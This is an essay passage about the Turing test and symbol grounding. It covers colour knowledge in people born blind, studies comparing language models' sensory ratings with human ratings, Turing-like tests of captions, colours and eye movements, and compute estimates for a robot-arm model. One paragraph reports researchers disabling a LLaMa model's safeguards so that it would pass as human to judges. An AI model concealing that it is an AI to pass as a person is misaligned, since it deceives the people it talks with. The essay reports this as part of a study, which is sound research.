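The argument from evolution is weak when applied to machines. An animal has to find food and escape predators before it can develop a language, but an engineer can supply a machine with electricity and start with the language. The dictionary comparison is more interesting, but the relations between words can convey more than it implies. Someone who read enough could work out that orange lies between red and yellow, and that lemons and canaries are about the same colour, without having seen any of them. This reader could not pick an orange jumper out of a pile, but Turing's interrogator cannot ask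 a witness to do that.

### Colour without sight

People who lack a sense provide a natural test of how much language can convey. Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if humanlike understanding depends on a body, models trained only on text cannot have it.

People born blind know a lot about colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that people born with limited vision represent colour concepts and respond to them much as sighted people do. In brain scans published in 2018 and 2020, the visual cortex of blind people did not represent the colours of objects, but a region towards the front of the temporal lobe did, and sighted people use the same region. The brain therefore seems to have a way of storing facts about colour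 that doesn't require seeing it.

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Conversation seems to convey why things have their colours more reliably than it conveys the colours themselves.

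Turing's example of Helen Keller, who learnt language by touch, extends the point to two missing senses. Harnad replies that researchers should explain the normal case before the exceptions, and that a mind probably could not survive the loss of every sense. He is right that the human evidence does not cover this last case, because people who are blind or deaf can still touch things, move around and feel hungry. Nobody has learnt to talk without any senses, so only a machine could show whether it is possible.

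### Rating 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues tested four language models in essentially a large version of French's rating game, using about 4,442 real words. They drew on two existing sets of ratings by more than 4,000 people. Some ratings concern emotion, size or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and movements of five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it and how much by moving their torso.

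Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| Type of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size and other general features | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
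| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The first column shows the pattern that French and Harnad would expect, with the weakest agreement for the senses and movement. But GPT-4 accounts for all the successes in those two rows. On sight, touch and movements of the hand and arm, its answers agreed with people's slightly better than people's answers agreed with one another. On questions of that kind, it would have had a good chance of seeming more human than the human player in French's game.

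Training on images as well as text may explain some of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most on the ratings that people connect most closely with sight, and the strength of that connection accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. When Gemini, which was also trained on images, was compared with the text-only PaLM, the figure was 26%. The newer models differ from the older ones in other ways too, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of images.

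The results for taste suggest that images don't fully explain why GPT-4 agrees with people more than GPT-3.5 does. In the human ratings, taste has almost no connection with sight. GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was still 2.8 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was almost equal to it. Since neither model has ever tasted anything, GPT-4 presumably learnt more from what people write about food.

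Researchers have also compared how much people and models refer to the senses and other kinds of experience when they produce words freely. No model's correlation with the human responses exceeded 0.37, compared with more than 0.9 between people. The same models came much closer to human judgement when asked for ratings directly, and larger ones came closer still. A model may therefore be able to say that a flower has a scent when asked, but be less likely to mention it unprompted. Because conversation is mostly free production, such omissions might help an interrogator identify the machine.

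### How the predictions turned out

LLaMa is the best counterexample to Harnad's claim about the typed test. It learnt from text alone, so none of its computation was for seeing or moving, yet it won more than half of its games, even when they lasted fifteen minutes. Harnad could reply that fifteen minutes is too short, because his test lets people ask about anything for as long as they like. People might still detect a text-only machine over weeks of correspondence. But Harnad doubted that such a machine could talk coherently about objects at all, and he seems to have been wrong about that.

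French's prediction has also failed for ordinary interrogators, but it has not been tested with the kind he described, who collects a hundred ratings in advance. Jones and Bergen's volunteers did not do this. Such an experiment would be easy to run, but the interrogator would need to invent new words, because French's examples have been in print since 1990 and models may have read both the questions and his answers.

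French was right that the associations come from human lives. LLaMa acquired them from text written by people who had lived those lives. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. A machine can converse without perceiving anything because it learned from what a great many people perceived and wrote about. Turing's separation therefore works for a machine in use, but less well for how the machine acquired its knowledge.

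### Judging captions, colours and eye movements

A typed game cannot test whether machines imitate human perception as well as they imitate human talk. In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared the two directly in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 trials with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In a typical trial, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and said whether it came from a person or a machine.

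The three language tasks were writing captions for photographs, giving the first word a cue word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour in a picture, naming three things in it, and moving the eyes over it. A preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task. A score of 50% in the average column means judges could not tell people from machines.

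| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged human | Average accuracy of human judges | Average accuracy of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 54% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 53% | 53% | Higher than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 55% | 39% | 58% | Lower than people |
| Naming objects | 53% | 37% | 58% | 81% |
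| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

Judges were about equally accurate on language and vision. They were more suspicious in the colour and object tasks. There they mistook fewer than two in five machine answers for human ones, but they also doubted more of the human answers. By this measure, machines imitated people's reports of what they see almost as well as their use of language.

However, the comparison overstates how well the machines do on vision. Someone who names a colour or three objects leaves out nearly everything they saw. Judges are also not very good at reading eye movements. They did no better than chance when Zhang and colleagues showed them eye movements laid over the wrong picture, although they noticed when the eye stayed fixed on one random point. The classifiers, which are simple statistical programs, found clear differences between human and machine eye movements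 that people missed.

Human judges were closer to chance on word association than on any other task, although French's argument implies that this task should expose machines most easily if a lifetime of experience shapes people's associations. The classifier did far better than the judges. The machines, which included GPT-3 and a much older program called Word2Vec, therefore did make different associations from people, but it took statistics to detect the difference. French's interrogator, who compares each witness with averages from a poll, works more like the classifier than like an ordinary judge.

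Most of these judges could not ask questions. In a live version of the conversation task, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo and identified the machine every time. They could sometimes tell because the model said it was an AI and refused to answer. The researchers then ran 188 more trials with a 70-billion-parameter LLaMa model whose safeguards they had disabled. It fooled some of the 28 judges, though judges detected it more easily in longer conversations. No vision task had a live version, so the study does not show how a machine would do if a judge could point at part of a picture and ask about it.

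Newer models still make surprising mistakes about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the front mugs in a picture of several coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and letting the models reason for longer reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors on questions about text and symbols.

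The 73% is a share of the mistakes, so it does not mean that models misread most pictures. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, which makes the test a search for weak spots. But they found more weak spots in vision than anywhere else, and a typed test would never reveal these errors, because an interrogator at a teleprinter cannot show the machine a photograph of coffee mugs. She can ask which letter a capital N becomes when it lies on its side, but a machine may have read that the answer is Z.

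### What eyes and hands might cost

Perception can require little computation when the task is narrow. Carlsmith's example program needs only about 1/600 of the FLOP/s that LLaMa averaged during a conversation to label ten photographs a second. But a robot must also decide how to respond to what it sees, and it can't take half a minute to do so when a glass is falling.

OpenVLA, a model for controlling robot arms that researchers at Stanford and other institutions released in 2024, gives an idea of the difference. It has about seven billion parameters, most of them from an earlier Llama language model. It turns each camera image into 256 tokens, reads them with a short written instruction, and produces seven tokens that specify the arm's next movement. That is about 290 tokens per movement. On a high-end consumer graphics card, it makes about six movements a second, which requires

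2 × 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 290 × 6 ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

This is four times LLaMa's average rate in a five-minute game, although LLaMa has almost 60 times as many parameters. The reason is the number of tokens. LLaMa handled about 2,000 in 252 seconds, or eight a second, while the robot model handles about 1,740 a second. If a model of LLaMa's size watched the world at that pace, it would need

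2 × 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 1,740 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s

This is slightly more than the middle estimate for the whole human brain. The match is a coincidence, since nobody knows how large a model would have to be to see and move like a person, and engineers could use a small model for fast movements and a large one for talk. But the ratio of about 200 between the two token rates roughly measures how much computation Turing's test avoids by using a teleprinter. It fits Moravec's view that sensing and moving take far more computation than reasoning.

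OpenVLA moves objects around on a table, which is a tiny part of what the Total Turing Test requires. A robot that passed would also have to tie shoelaces, catch a ball, find its way through a crowd and learn new skills by watching other people. LLaMa's games set an upper limit on the computation needed for a short typed conversation, but no robot has yet set one for the abilities that Turing left out.
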